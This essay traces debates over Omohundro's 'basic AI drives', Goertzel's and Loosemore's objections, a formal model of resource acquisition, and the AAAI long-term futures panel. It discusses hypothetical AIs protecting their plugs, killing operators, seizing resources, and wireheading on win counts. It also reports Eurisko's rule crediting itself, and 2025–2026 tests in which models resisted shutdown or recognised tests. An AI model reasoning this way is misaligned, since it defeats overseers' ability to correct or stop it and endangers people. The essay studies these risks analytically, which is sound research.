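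Omohundro called these cases odd, but five years later *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) described some that seem less odd. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals, and a defeated military system would accept new goals that kept some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. By the same reasoning, people could get an AI to accept a corrected goal by credibly threatening to switch it off, until it became strong enough to ignore the threat.

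Omohundro also distinguished between the goal of winning games and the goal of having a high win count. A chess robot probably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its utility function refers to that count, the robot does best by ignoring chess and increasing the number directly. Omohundro compared this to "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains constantly pressed a button and refused food. He argued that the problem disappears if the designer defines utility by what should happen in the world.

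Something similar had already happened in Eurisko, Lenat's program of self-modifying rules. Mark Waser, who became one of Omohundro's critics, quotes Lenat's account in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (Waser 2014). One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote soon had nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture, this rule listed itself among the discoverers. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. Omohundro's advice would have given Lenat a goal but not a method for reaching it, because a program learns about the world only through its inputs and its own records.

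### Self-protection and resources

A chess robot can't win games while it is switched off. Suppose it expects to win another 10,000 games if it keeps running, but estimates a 5 percent chance that its operator will unplug it tomorrow. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 games. If it can make the plug completely safe by giving up the time it needs to win ten games, its expected utility is 9,990 games, so it protects the plug. Omohundro argued that if the operator keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill the operator, because its chess utility function assigns no penalty to murder.

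The same calculation can favour obedience. If the operator will probably notice a guarded plug and scrap the robot, the robot does better by leaving the plug alone. Part of Omohundro's remedy relied on this. In a talk in November 2007, he said that even agents without a conscience behave well if society reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain. He did not think people would be powerful enough to enforce this on advanced AIs themselves, and expected that they would need other AIs to do it. He also wanted designers to give AIs altruistic goals from the start, and compared these designers to the framers of the US constitution.

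The most alarming drive is the one to acquire resources. Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), so having more of these would help with almost any goal. The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. "You're building a chess machine," Omohundro told the summit, "and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." The robot has a reason to leave the earth because most resources are in space.

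Omohundro did not think all the drives were bad. The drive for efficiency leads a system to move resources to the parts that would use them best, until a little more would be equally useful in every part. The drive for creativity leads it to look for new ways to meet its goals, and he thought music, love and poetry could arise this way.

The argument for the resource drive doesn't cover every goal. Omohundro's robot is built to win as many games as possible, so more resources are always useful to it. A robot built to win one game and then switch itself off would need far fewer, though extra computing power might still improve its chances of winning. At the summit, Omohundro mentioned goals with built-in limits on resources, but he expected the pressure to acquire more to remain.

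### Chess programs and agents in the world

The chess robot example has also misled people about which systems the argument covers. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves its programmers let it consider. Deep Blue could not calculate anything about its power supply. More computing power would have made it better at chess, but it still could not have thought about the people around it.

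This is correct about Deep Blue, but Omohundro was describing a robot that can predict the effects of its actions in the world and choose among them. The Utrecht project accepted that one should expect such tactics from a chess player that can also act outside the game. Many AI systems can now act in the world, because companies use them as agents that write and run software, send messages and spend money. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some current models resisted shutdown or replacement in contrived scenarios, though how often depended heavily on their instructions.

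### Does a capable agent have to maximize expected utility?

Philosophers have since found the step from avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility weaker than Omohundro suggested. For most of the theorem's axioms, they can show that an agent that breaks the axiom can be led step by step into a certain loss, as in the tour of three cities. But they have no such argument for the axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must accept some gamble between A and C in place of B, provided that C is unlikely enough. Someone who refuses to take any risk of C, however small, breaks the axiom. They may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, which looks excessive, but they get a lower risk in return.

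An agent with circular preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right series of trades. Imagine a company whose three directors vote on where to put its headquarters. The first ranks the cities Memphis, New York, Chicago; the second New York, Chicago, Memphis; and the third Chicago, Memphis, New York. A majority then prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, as in Omohundro's example. Yet companies whose boards vote by majority survive in competitive markets, and they don't repeatedly pay to move their headquarters from one city to the next. Removing every inconsistency also takes computing power that an AI could use for something else. A self-improving AI might sensibly fix only the vulnerabilities that cause it losses.

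More basically, the theorem doesn't limit what the utility function can be about. The traveller who goes in circles is consistent if they value being in New York on Monday, in Memphis on Tuesday and in Chicago on Wednesday. A robot that always lets its operator unplug it is also maximizing a utility function, one that gives that behaviour the highest score. Omohundro's prediction that AIs will resist shutdown comes from his assumption, which the theorem doesn't support, that their utility depends on later results in the world, such as the number of games won.

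These criticisms are stronger against Omohundro's claim that all designs converge than against the drives themselves. A robot that makes plans and has the goal of winning games next year has a reason to stay switched on, even if its preferences violate several axioms. So the question is which goals AIs will have and how far ahead they will plan to achieve them.

### Goertzel's objections

Goertzel argued about this with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute in April and May 2012. By then Bostrom had restated the drives as a thesis that some intermediate goals are useful for a "wide range" of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), Goertzel accepts that these intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, but denies that many intelligent agents are therefore likely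 to pursue them, because a wide range is not nearly all goals and the AIs that people build might fall outside it. He thought the inference would work if something like natural selection produced the AIs, because selection favours whatever survives and spreads, but engineers might design them carefully instead.

Muehlhauser replied that intelligent systems make plans rather than merely follow fixed rules, so they will find the intermediate steps that help them. This is a good answer for any system whose goal is in the range, but it does not show how many of the AIs people build will have such goals.

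Goertzel also doubted that a superintelligence would have a foolish goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", according to which an agent's intelligence and goals are closely related in practice, even if any combination is possible in principle. He thought an AI that began with an idiotic goal would probably end up with a better one. Muehlhauser could not see why the AI would judge its goal stupid and replace it when it had every reason to keep it. Goertzel did not explain what would cause the change, and some intelligent people have willingly spent years on the digits of pi.

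Today's AI companies train their models on human writing and judgements, so the models' goals are not a random sample of all possible goals. This supports Goertzel's view that what matters is the goals AIs are likely to have in practice. It is less reassuring about Omohundro's drives, because sensible goals can produce them too. An AI with the goal of curing cancer also has a reason to stay switched on and to acquire laboratories.

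Goertzel ended by saying that both sides had strong intuitions and weak arguments. The Institute's members felt sure that advanced AIs would share certain drives, but could only show that a wide range of AIs might. He was confident that his own system, OpenCog, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but admitted he could only argue that this was plausible.

### Waser's claim that intelligence leads to ethics

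Waser accepted that intelligent agents would share some intermediate goals, but expected cooperation to be one of them. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (Waser 2008), which he presented at a symposium in Virginia eight months after AGI-08, he argued that ethical behaviour is an "attractor" for intelligent systems, meaning a state towards which they tend to move. He cited humanity as evidence, arguing that anyone with enough foresight realizes that selfishness works only until others retaliate. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Waser 2008), a paper for AGI-09, he blamed people's unethical behaviour on their limited foresight and intelligence.

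Goertzel, who would later reject Omohundro's drives, found the weak point in Waser's argument within a week. In *Ethics as an Attractor* (Goertzel 2008), a blog post of 14 November, he suggested that it might hold only among agents of roughly equal ability. People who oppress others risk a revolt because the oppressed are about as capable as they are. He thought the members of a vastly more capable group might treat one another ethically and exploit everyone else. Waser answered in the comments that slavery had ended because it was economically worse than cooperation, not because of revolts. Goertzel pointed out that the slaves had never been much less capable than their owners, so the example did not test his point.

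Joshua Fox and Shulman made a similar objection in 2010, asking what would happen if an AI were too powerful for people to threaten. Waser replied in 2014 that many different minds do better than one enormous mind, so sociability would eventually win. But he conceded that an AI with badly designed motives could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He now wanted designers to build in moral emotions that the AI could not change. He and Omohundro still disagreed about what behaviour intelligence leads to, but both thought that safety depended on what designers built in at the start.

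### A formal model of the drive for resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute was by then. Their model divides the universe into n regions. An agent acts in each region, and its actions can use up resources or produce them. Its utility is the sum of a separate utility for the final state of each region:

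U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows the best plan its resources allow. It is indifferent to what happens in a region if that region's term in its utility function is the same whatever happens there.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region h, where people live. Suppose also that it can gain resources there and eventually recover whatever it uses to get them, as when solar panels generate as much energy as went into making them. If those resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without any resources from outside, then every optimal plan takes resources from region h. This is still true if the agent cares somewhat about region h, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

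Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a universe made of bits. An agent can destroy a bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose region h contains 0110, another region contains 0000, and the agent cares only about filling the other region with 1s. It burns all four bits in region h and uses the energy to turn 0000 into 1111. If it wants 1s in region h as well, it changes or burns almost every 0 there. People who cared about the original pattern would lose it in both cases.

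In the model, Waser's hope is met as long as the agent gains more from trading with people than from taking their resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought that this would usually hold while the agent was not much stronger than humanity as a whole. They argued that the much greater supply of energy in space would not make a powerful AI leave people alone, because it could take both. It would leave the earth alone only if exploiting it used more resources than it yielded. Each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and they thought it implausible that this would not be worth collecting.

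They admitted that their theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model assumes an agent that maximizes utility and always finds the best plan, so it can't show that real AIs will become like that. It also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, where nothing can damage it. Modelling self-preservation requires a special rule, for example that the agent can no longer act once certain regions reach certain states. The mathematics therefore supports the drive for resources much better than the drive for self-preservation.

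## The view of AGI builders that safety would come through gradual development

Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore were both trying to build AGI and thought it could go badly wrong, but they rejected the view that building it would probably be fatal unless someone first proved the design safe. They wanted to learn how AGIs behave by building and comparing early ones, and Goertzel also expected to teach these early systems.

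The AGI builders agreed with the Singularity Institute on a good deal. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with the points on which Muehlhauser thought the two men agreed: AGI was likely this century, it could destroy humanity, and making it turn out well would take careful effort. They disagreed about what that effort should consist of.

### Slow growth in a human economy

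The disagreement goes back at least to 2000. In a message of 24 October, Yudkowsky reported that he and Goertzel, who was then at the AI company Webmind, had been trading comments about Friendly AI on SL4. He thought Goertzel might be imagining an AI that would surpass people but grow in intelligence slowly and still operate within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or failing that, that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

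Goertzel could have accepted the second request without changing his forecast. If the safeguards for a fast takeoff also work in a slow one and require few extra resources, a builder should include them whichever he expects. But Goertzel came to think that they were impractical, because an AGI with guaranteed goals would need far more computing power than anyone could supply.

In an essay of May 2002, Goertzel considered what would happen to an AI's values as it rewrote itself, and proposed that some value systems are more likely than others to survive repeated self-modification. He suggested that the durable ones have the structure of a "dual network", in which values form both a hierarchy and a web of associations. He wanted to give his own system, Novamente, such values partly by programming them and partly by teaching it through experience. This was a conjecture, and nobody had a self-modifying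 AGI to test it on. By the following year he expected a semi-hard takeoff, which made the question more urgent for him too.

### Teaching an early AGI

In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel asked how people should teach ethics to AGIs of roughly human intelligence. They expected these systems to learn largely by imitation, as children do, so an AGI would be likely to pick up bad behaviour from the people around it. If its teachers preached honesty but cheated one another, it would learn hypocrisy. Bugaj and Goertzel acknowledged that failing to teach an AGI ethics could have much graver consequences than failing with a child.

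They wanted an AGI to act in ways it would be glad to see others copy. Its principles should fit together logically, make sense to others, and be ones it would be happy to see as universal laws. They also thought nobody should expect an AGI to follow a principle until it had seen many examples of it in action, because it would judge new cases by comparing them with old ones. They therefore wanted AGIs to grow up in rich social settings and not simply receive a list of rules. They admitted that no one can meet all five demands at once, so an AGI would have to balance them according to the situation.

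Bugaj and Goertzel thought people should follow the same principles towards AGIs. They objected to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must obey human orders, which they considered a call for slavery. They thought an AGI brought up under such a rule might turn on its makers like a malicious teenager. They also doubted that anyone could stop an AGI from modifying itself, since an intelligent one could learn to program and rewrite its code with the same tools its makers had used. They hoped that by then it would want to use this ability for everyone's benefit.

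The AGI-08 workshop where Omohundro presented his work on AI drives also included a paper by Goertzel and Bugaj, "Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems". They distinguished four stages, drawing on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children's thinking develops and Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral development.

| Stage | Kind of thinking it needs | Treatment of others |
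|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | An infant's or young child's | Erratic empathy, with no consistent regard for others |
| Conventional | Reasoning about concrete situations | A sense of fairness and law, and empathy mainly for those who are similar |
| Mature | Formal, abstract reasoning | Coherent principles, and concern that extends to unfamiliar people and situations |
| Enlightened | Reflection on one's own mind | Broad compassion, and willingness to revise one's deepest beliefs |

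On this theory, a system advances mainly because its thinking develops. Once it can reason formally, it naturally begins to look for universal, consistent principles. To reach the mature stage, it must also combine inference (working out what follows from a principle) with simulation (imagining another's situation) in a suitable social setting. For example, a robot toddler that has snatched a toy can infer that it broke a rule and simulate how the other child feels. The system becomes enlightened by applying the same demands for universality and consistency to its own mind.

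If this theory is right, greater intelligence makes an AGI easier to live with, at least when people bring it up well. But a system can simulate another person's feelings without caring about them. Some human psychopaths reason well and predict other people's feelings accurately, and they use this ability to manipulate them. The theory therefore works only if the AGI's design also leads it to care about the feelings it simulates. Bugaj and Goertzel thought an AGI designed to learn by imitation could acquire this concern from good teachers, but in 2008 no AGI existed to test the idea on.

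### Loosemore's machine that chooses its own motives

Loosemore (2005) thought that an AGI might not need teachers to become compassionate. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, a message to SL4 of 17 August, he assumed that a seed AI would have an intelligence and, underneath it, a separate motivational system that determines what gives the AI pleasure. He thought the AI would need at least curiosity, or it would do nothing.

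He distinguished between having a motive and understanding it. When he was under stress, he sometimes shouted at his son and regretted it afterwards. He would have switched off his anger permanently if he could. He argued that this wish came from self-knowledge, not from another built-in motive. An AI would have the same self-knowledge and be able to make the change, so its final motives might be quite different from its original ones.

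Loosemore then imagined an AI, motivated only by curiosity, that studies its own blueprint and realises it could make itself enjoy anything, including turning the world into paperclips. He compared its options to infinite series, which either converge or diverge. If it chose to enjoy making paperclips or killing, or remained indifferent to morality, it might sooner or later destroy all sentient beings, so he called these choices divergent. He called compassion convergent because it would limit every later experiment the AI made with its motives. He thought the AI would be slightly inclined to choose compassion, since it would know that sentient beings had produced its thoughts and feelings.

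Loosemore also expected the first AI that made this choice to shut down all its rivals until it could redesign their motives. In his future, as in Yudkowsky's, one AI would decide what happens to everyone. The outcome would depend on a single decision, and by his own account the AI would be only slightly inclined to make the right one.

In the same message, Loosemore quoted an objection from Brian Atkins, who had helped found the Singularity Institute. Atkins argued that an AI that wants only to make paperclips has no reason to override that goal, a point Yudkowsky later made with his example of the pill. Loosemore replied that the paperclip machine was a different kind of creature, one without self-knowledge, and that enough understanding can override a built-in motive.

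Loosemore's example doesn't show this. He presumably regretted shouting because he loved his son, so he was judging one of his motives by another. A father who felt only anger would have no reason to regret it. Likewise, an AI with no preference between compassion and paperclips has no reason to lean towards compassion, and any preference it does have came from its design or its upbringing. Loosemore's better point was that an AI with several motives might change the balance between them in ways that are hard to foresee, but that is a reason for more caution.

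Loosemore later made a different argument on the AGI list, about what designers could do. He contrasted a machine that stores its goals as explicit statements with one whose behaviour comes from many urges and constraints combined. He argued that an explicit goal such as "improve thyself" is so vague that nobody can say how the machine will interpret it. In the second design, self-improvement is only a tendency, as it is in most people, who improve themselves without obsessing over it. Loosemore concluded that Omohundro's drives did not apply to AIs in general.

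Waser answered that any set of urges and constraints is equivalent to a utility function, their weighted sum, and that a machine able to optimize could work out that function and pursue it. He conceded that Loosemore's design was safer because it had no mechanism for optimizing the whole system. But he expected people to add one because they would want a machine that could improve itself.

### Proof or experiment

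In September 2005, Michael Wilson, an AI programmer who defended the Institute's approach on SL4, explained to Goertzel that its demand for predictability meant assurance that an AGI's goals would stay within certain bounds as it changed, not a forecast of everything it would think or do. He argued that a changing system of goals is highly unpredictable without strong constraints, and that people who are confident something will work but have no technical argument for it are usually wrong.

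Wilson acknowledged that when he first accepted these constraints, they seemed to rule out every powerful technique he knew, including genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own structure. After further research, he believed he could replace them all with methods that allowed strong verification, though he offered this only as a personal opinion. If verification proved impossible, he thought developers should perhaps go ahead with the best methods they had. He also accepted that someone could build an AGI without following these constraints, and wrote that he would sleep better if they couldn't.

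Loosemore considered proof the wrong standard. In an October passage that Wilson quoted, he compared proving how an AGI will behave to proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. He proposed searching for stable designs by experiment. A researcher would build 100 different cognitive systems, give them the same data, compare what happened inside them, and move on to another 100 the following week.

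Wilson thought Loosemore's general idea was reasonable and similar to experiments with goal systems that Goertzel had long favoured. But he doubted that people could invent a hundred designs in a week unless the designs were very simple or very similar. Lenat had already tried hundreds of hand-made heuristics in Eurisko. Loosemore also wanted to compare complete AGIs, although nobody had built one yet.

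Neither method was available in 2005, since the Institute had no design it could verify and Loosemore had no AGIs to compare. Goertzel added a theoretical objection in the 2012 dialogue. Wilson's verifiable AGI had to reason consistently by the rules of probability, but the mathematical arguments for those rules assume unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser replied that a limited mind can still approximate the ideal. That is true, but a proof about the ideal reasoner does not cover a machine that only approximates it.

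### The "Scary Idea"

By 2010 the argument had become heated. When Goertzel blogged about his current AGI project, OpenCog, many of the Institute's sympathisers commented that they hoped it would fail. One compared building an AGI without being 100 percent sure of its safety to committing the Holocaust. This was awkward because the Institute had helped fund OpenCog's launch in 2008 and had given Goertzel the title of director of research.

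His answer was dated 29 October and also published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). It attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", which held that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for this idea, so he put one together from four claims.

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
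2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages harming others, but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. He disagreed much more with the rest. He considered human values robust because they had changed over the centuries and took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever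 human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion on how a hard takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but had not been proven so, and he expected experiments with early AGIs to reveal what the outcome depends on.

He also doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible. A proof about a computer relies on a theory of physics, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched one design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He still believed it was closer to provable safety than anything the Institute had published.

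Goertzel proposed to build artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video-game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about one of them having a hard takeoff. He also objected to delay, summing up his view of excessive caution as "you're killing my grandma", because people were dying of diseases that AGI could help to cure.

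Goertzel's objections weaken the conclusion but do not remove the danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of a hard takeoff at 50 percent, and the chance that it would end in extinction if the AGI had no proof of safety also at 50 percent. The combined risk for such an AGI is 25 percent, which is well short of "highly likely", but few people would accept it. Goertzel gave no figures, and said he did not know how to estimate the chance of a hard takeoff with any confidence. He could fairly say that nobody had shown catastrophe to be probable, but he had not shown that the risk was low.

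Readers of LessWrong discussed the essay at length in *Ben Goertzel* (2010). Some thought he had misunderstood what the Institute meant by fragile values. They thought the Institute worried less that a good copy of human values would decay than that programmers would leave something out. Goertzel called human values too fuzzy and changeable to write down, so he wanted to convey them through everyday contact. He also feared that malicious people would hastily build a superhuman AGI that would then do harm of its own accord. Another reader asked how this differed from the Scary Idea, and the only difference is who makes the mistake.

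The readers also argued about Waser's idea that an intelligent AGI would cooperate with people out of self-interest. One appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by leaving some to others. An AGI that is a hundred times faster than people at research and ten times faster at farming does best to concentrate on research and buy any food it needs from them. The reply was that this assumes the AGI can't replace the farmers. If it can easily turn them or their land into more productive machines, it gains by doing so. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, lists the belief that sufficiently smart AIs would feel empathy among the common arguments for rushing to build superintelligence.

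Some of the Institute's own audience shared Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, which appeared on LessWrong three days after his essay, objected that people were quoting probabilities without the reasoning needed to check them. The Institute did have a short statement of its case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. It started from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and described the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe, a milder claim than the one Goertzel attacked.

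Goertzel later proposed a middle course between holding back AGI development and plunging ahead recklessly. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee a friendly AGI. Their suggestions included teaching an AGI according to its stage of development and making sure that the first rounds of self-improvement were slow. The second suggestion went some way towards what Yudkowsky had asked of Goertzel in 2000, since Goertzel now wanted builders to enforce slow growth instead of relying on it to happen by itself.

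### Whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones

Both sides would have been glad to study a robot with a toddler's intelligence, but they disagreed about how much they could learn from it about a machine more intelligent than its makers.

Suppose a robot butler works for 1,000 days and never harms anyone. If p is the chance that it does harm on any one day, the chance of such a clean record is

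(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The owner can therefore be fairly confident that the daily risk is below 0.3 percent, and can lower that figure by watching for longer. But the calculation assumes that future days will be like past ones. On none of those 1,000 days could the butler have overpowered everyone who might switch it off, so its record says very little about what it would do if it could. One of the LessWrong readers made the same point from experience with ordinary software. Programs nearly always have faults in situations that nobody has tested, and the situation that matters most here is one that nobody can safely test.

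Goertzel's best answer is that researchers don't have to leap from a toddler-level AI to a superintelligence. If progress is gradual, each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, and researchers can check their theory at every step. A good theory can also predict cases beyond the ones it came from, as engineers predict how a large bridge will behave from tests on steel bars. But gradual progress can still cross a threshold, as Fermi's pile did with its 57th layer. Here the threshold is the point at which an AI could resist correction if it wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares still make this their central objection in their 2025 book. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and that those methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

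AI companies have largely followed the first part of Goertzel's plan, and they have learned things that nobody could have learned in 2005. In tests in 2025 and 2026, for example, some models resisted shutdown. Researchers discovered this behaviour in systems too weak to do much harm with it, which is the kind of discovery Goertzel had hoped early AGIs would make possible. However, the results varied too much with the models' instructions to provide a theory that could predict a stronger system's behaviour. By 2025 researchers had also found that leading models can often tell a test from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use, and more capable models are likely to be better at recognising tests.

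Goertzel's plan also required people to act on what they learned. He listed a pause as one option once humanity had a theory of AGI ethics, but he wrote in the same essay that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, somebody would take the next step even if early experiments showed it was too dangerous.

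## Why most academic AI researchers expected no intelligence explosion

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute argued about how to make AGI safe because both expected someone to build it. Most academic AI researchers thought the question was premature. In April 2001, just after the Institute released *Creating Friendly AI*, McCullagh (2001) reported in the Wired News article *Making HAL Your Pal* that academics did not seem interested. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, told him, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Seven years later, a professional society for AI researchers took up the subject. Most of the experts it chose were not much more worried, though they were more polite.

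### The AAAI panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They were prominent in the field, such as Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won a race for self-driving cars in 2005, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. AAAI asked them to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent computers, and cited Good and Vinge on the subject.

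The panel worked in three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of progress and the control of AI. Milind Tambe's group was meant to consider which advances might be disruptive and when they might come, though its subject in the panel's report was "shorter-term challenges". David Waltz's group covered ethics and law.

After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, and the chairs chose the site partly for that reason. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that the two situations were very different. The biologists had recently learned to modify genes and had just paused some of their research. AI had made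 "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly described its pace as somewhat disappointing.

Six members of the panel, not including McAllester, presented its work at a one-hour conference session on 15 July 2009 (IJCAI, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). Eleven days later, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The panel's interim report, which Horvitz and Selman published in August, gave nearly the opposite impression.

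Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They attributed such ideas to futurists, science-fiction writers and the general public, and named Kurzweil and Asimov but not Yudkowsky or Omohundro. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the chairs did not say which works, so it is unclear from the report whether the panel had considered the arguments about an AI's goals.

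The panel still wanted more research on methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of the forms it might take. They thought technical work could then show how likely and how dangerous each form was.

McAllester's group also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort". The report does not give that rationale. The chairs called it an interim report, but AAAI's page on the panel links only to this document, the slides from the July session and the *New York Times* article. It was also odd to recommend both studying how likely an intelligence explosion was and reassuring people that it was unlikely.

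Someone later emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made progress in sharing the rationale. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen," he added. He had already explained what he meant to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described their conversation in *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would then make a better version of itself, which would do the same in turn. He thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually.

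Horvitz, who convened the panel, and McAllester, who chaired its group on control, were both less confident than its summary suggested. In a radio interview, Horvitz said that expecting a virtual receptionist to develop into something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. But when the interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had "mixed feelings". The summary was probably still right about the majority, since McAllester wrote on his blog that most academic computer scientists "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Some of the panel's members later changed their minds, and Horvitz went on to start a hundred-year study of AI.

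Other skeptics did give their reasons. The richest collection is *The Singularity* (2008), a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which also had an article by Hanson on the economics of a singularity. The editors asked ten scientists, engineers and investors whether a singularity would happen, and only three expected one within 70 years, according to a blog post about the issue, also titled *The Singularity* (2008). Few of the ten were AI researchers, so the count is weak evidence of opinion in the field, but the panel could have made the same arguments.

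Fortnow made a more basic objection, that people think in ways that computers never can. Most skeptics' doubts didn't depend on this claim. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks began his article for the issue with "I am a machine. So are you," but he still doubted that there would be a sudden singularity.

### Fifty years of slow progress

Researchers had been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s, and McCullagh remarked that for forty years success had seemed a decade or less away. The people who expected a singularity had not forecast any better. Yudkowsky told him in 2001 that he wouldn't be surprised if the next day's sunrise was the last before machines took the earth apart. When one researcher started a program he hoped would be something like an AI, Yudkowsky thought there was a 5 percent chance that the singularity was about to begin.

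The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely. He had grown up with predictions of domed cities and jet-pack commuting, and neither had arrived. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) objected to following the idea of exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge partly agreed, writing in the same issue that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment".

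This is a good argument against anyone who was sure that AGI was imminent, but it doesn't show that AGI was unlikely. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If people have tried for n years without success, and the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, the rule puts the chance that they succeed within the next t years at

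t / (n + t + 1)

After fifty years of failure, AI's chance of success in the next twenty is 20/71, or about 28 percent, by Laplace's rule of succession with each year counted as one trial. The chance reaches one half after 51 more years. The rule is crude and ignores the rapid growth in computing power, but someone who knew only that AI had failed for fifty years should have put the chance of success within a lifetime at about even.

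McAllester took a similar view on his blog, which *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, had told him that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. McAllester concluded that it was prudent to think about Friendly AI because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, later answered the argument with an example from physics. Ernest Rutherford confidently said that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible in their own field. But Russell chose a case where the skeptic was wrong, just as Pinker chose cases where the enthusiasts were wrong. Fermi's first reactor also came nine years after Szilard's idea.

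Later progress has overturned the argument that AI was advancing too slowly for an intelligence explosion. People could converse easily with computers within about fifteen years of the panel's report, as McAllester had thought possible. It is less clear whether AI has reached his second milestone, because AI models now do part of the work of developing their successors, but people still direct that work.

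### The distance to an intelligent machine

Some researchers thought the problem was too far off for anyone to work on usefully. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, gave this reason in McCullagh's article of 19 April 2001. He said that the challenges of building anything "reasonably intelligent" were so enormous that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

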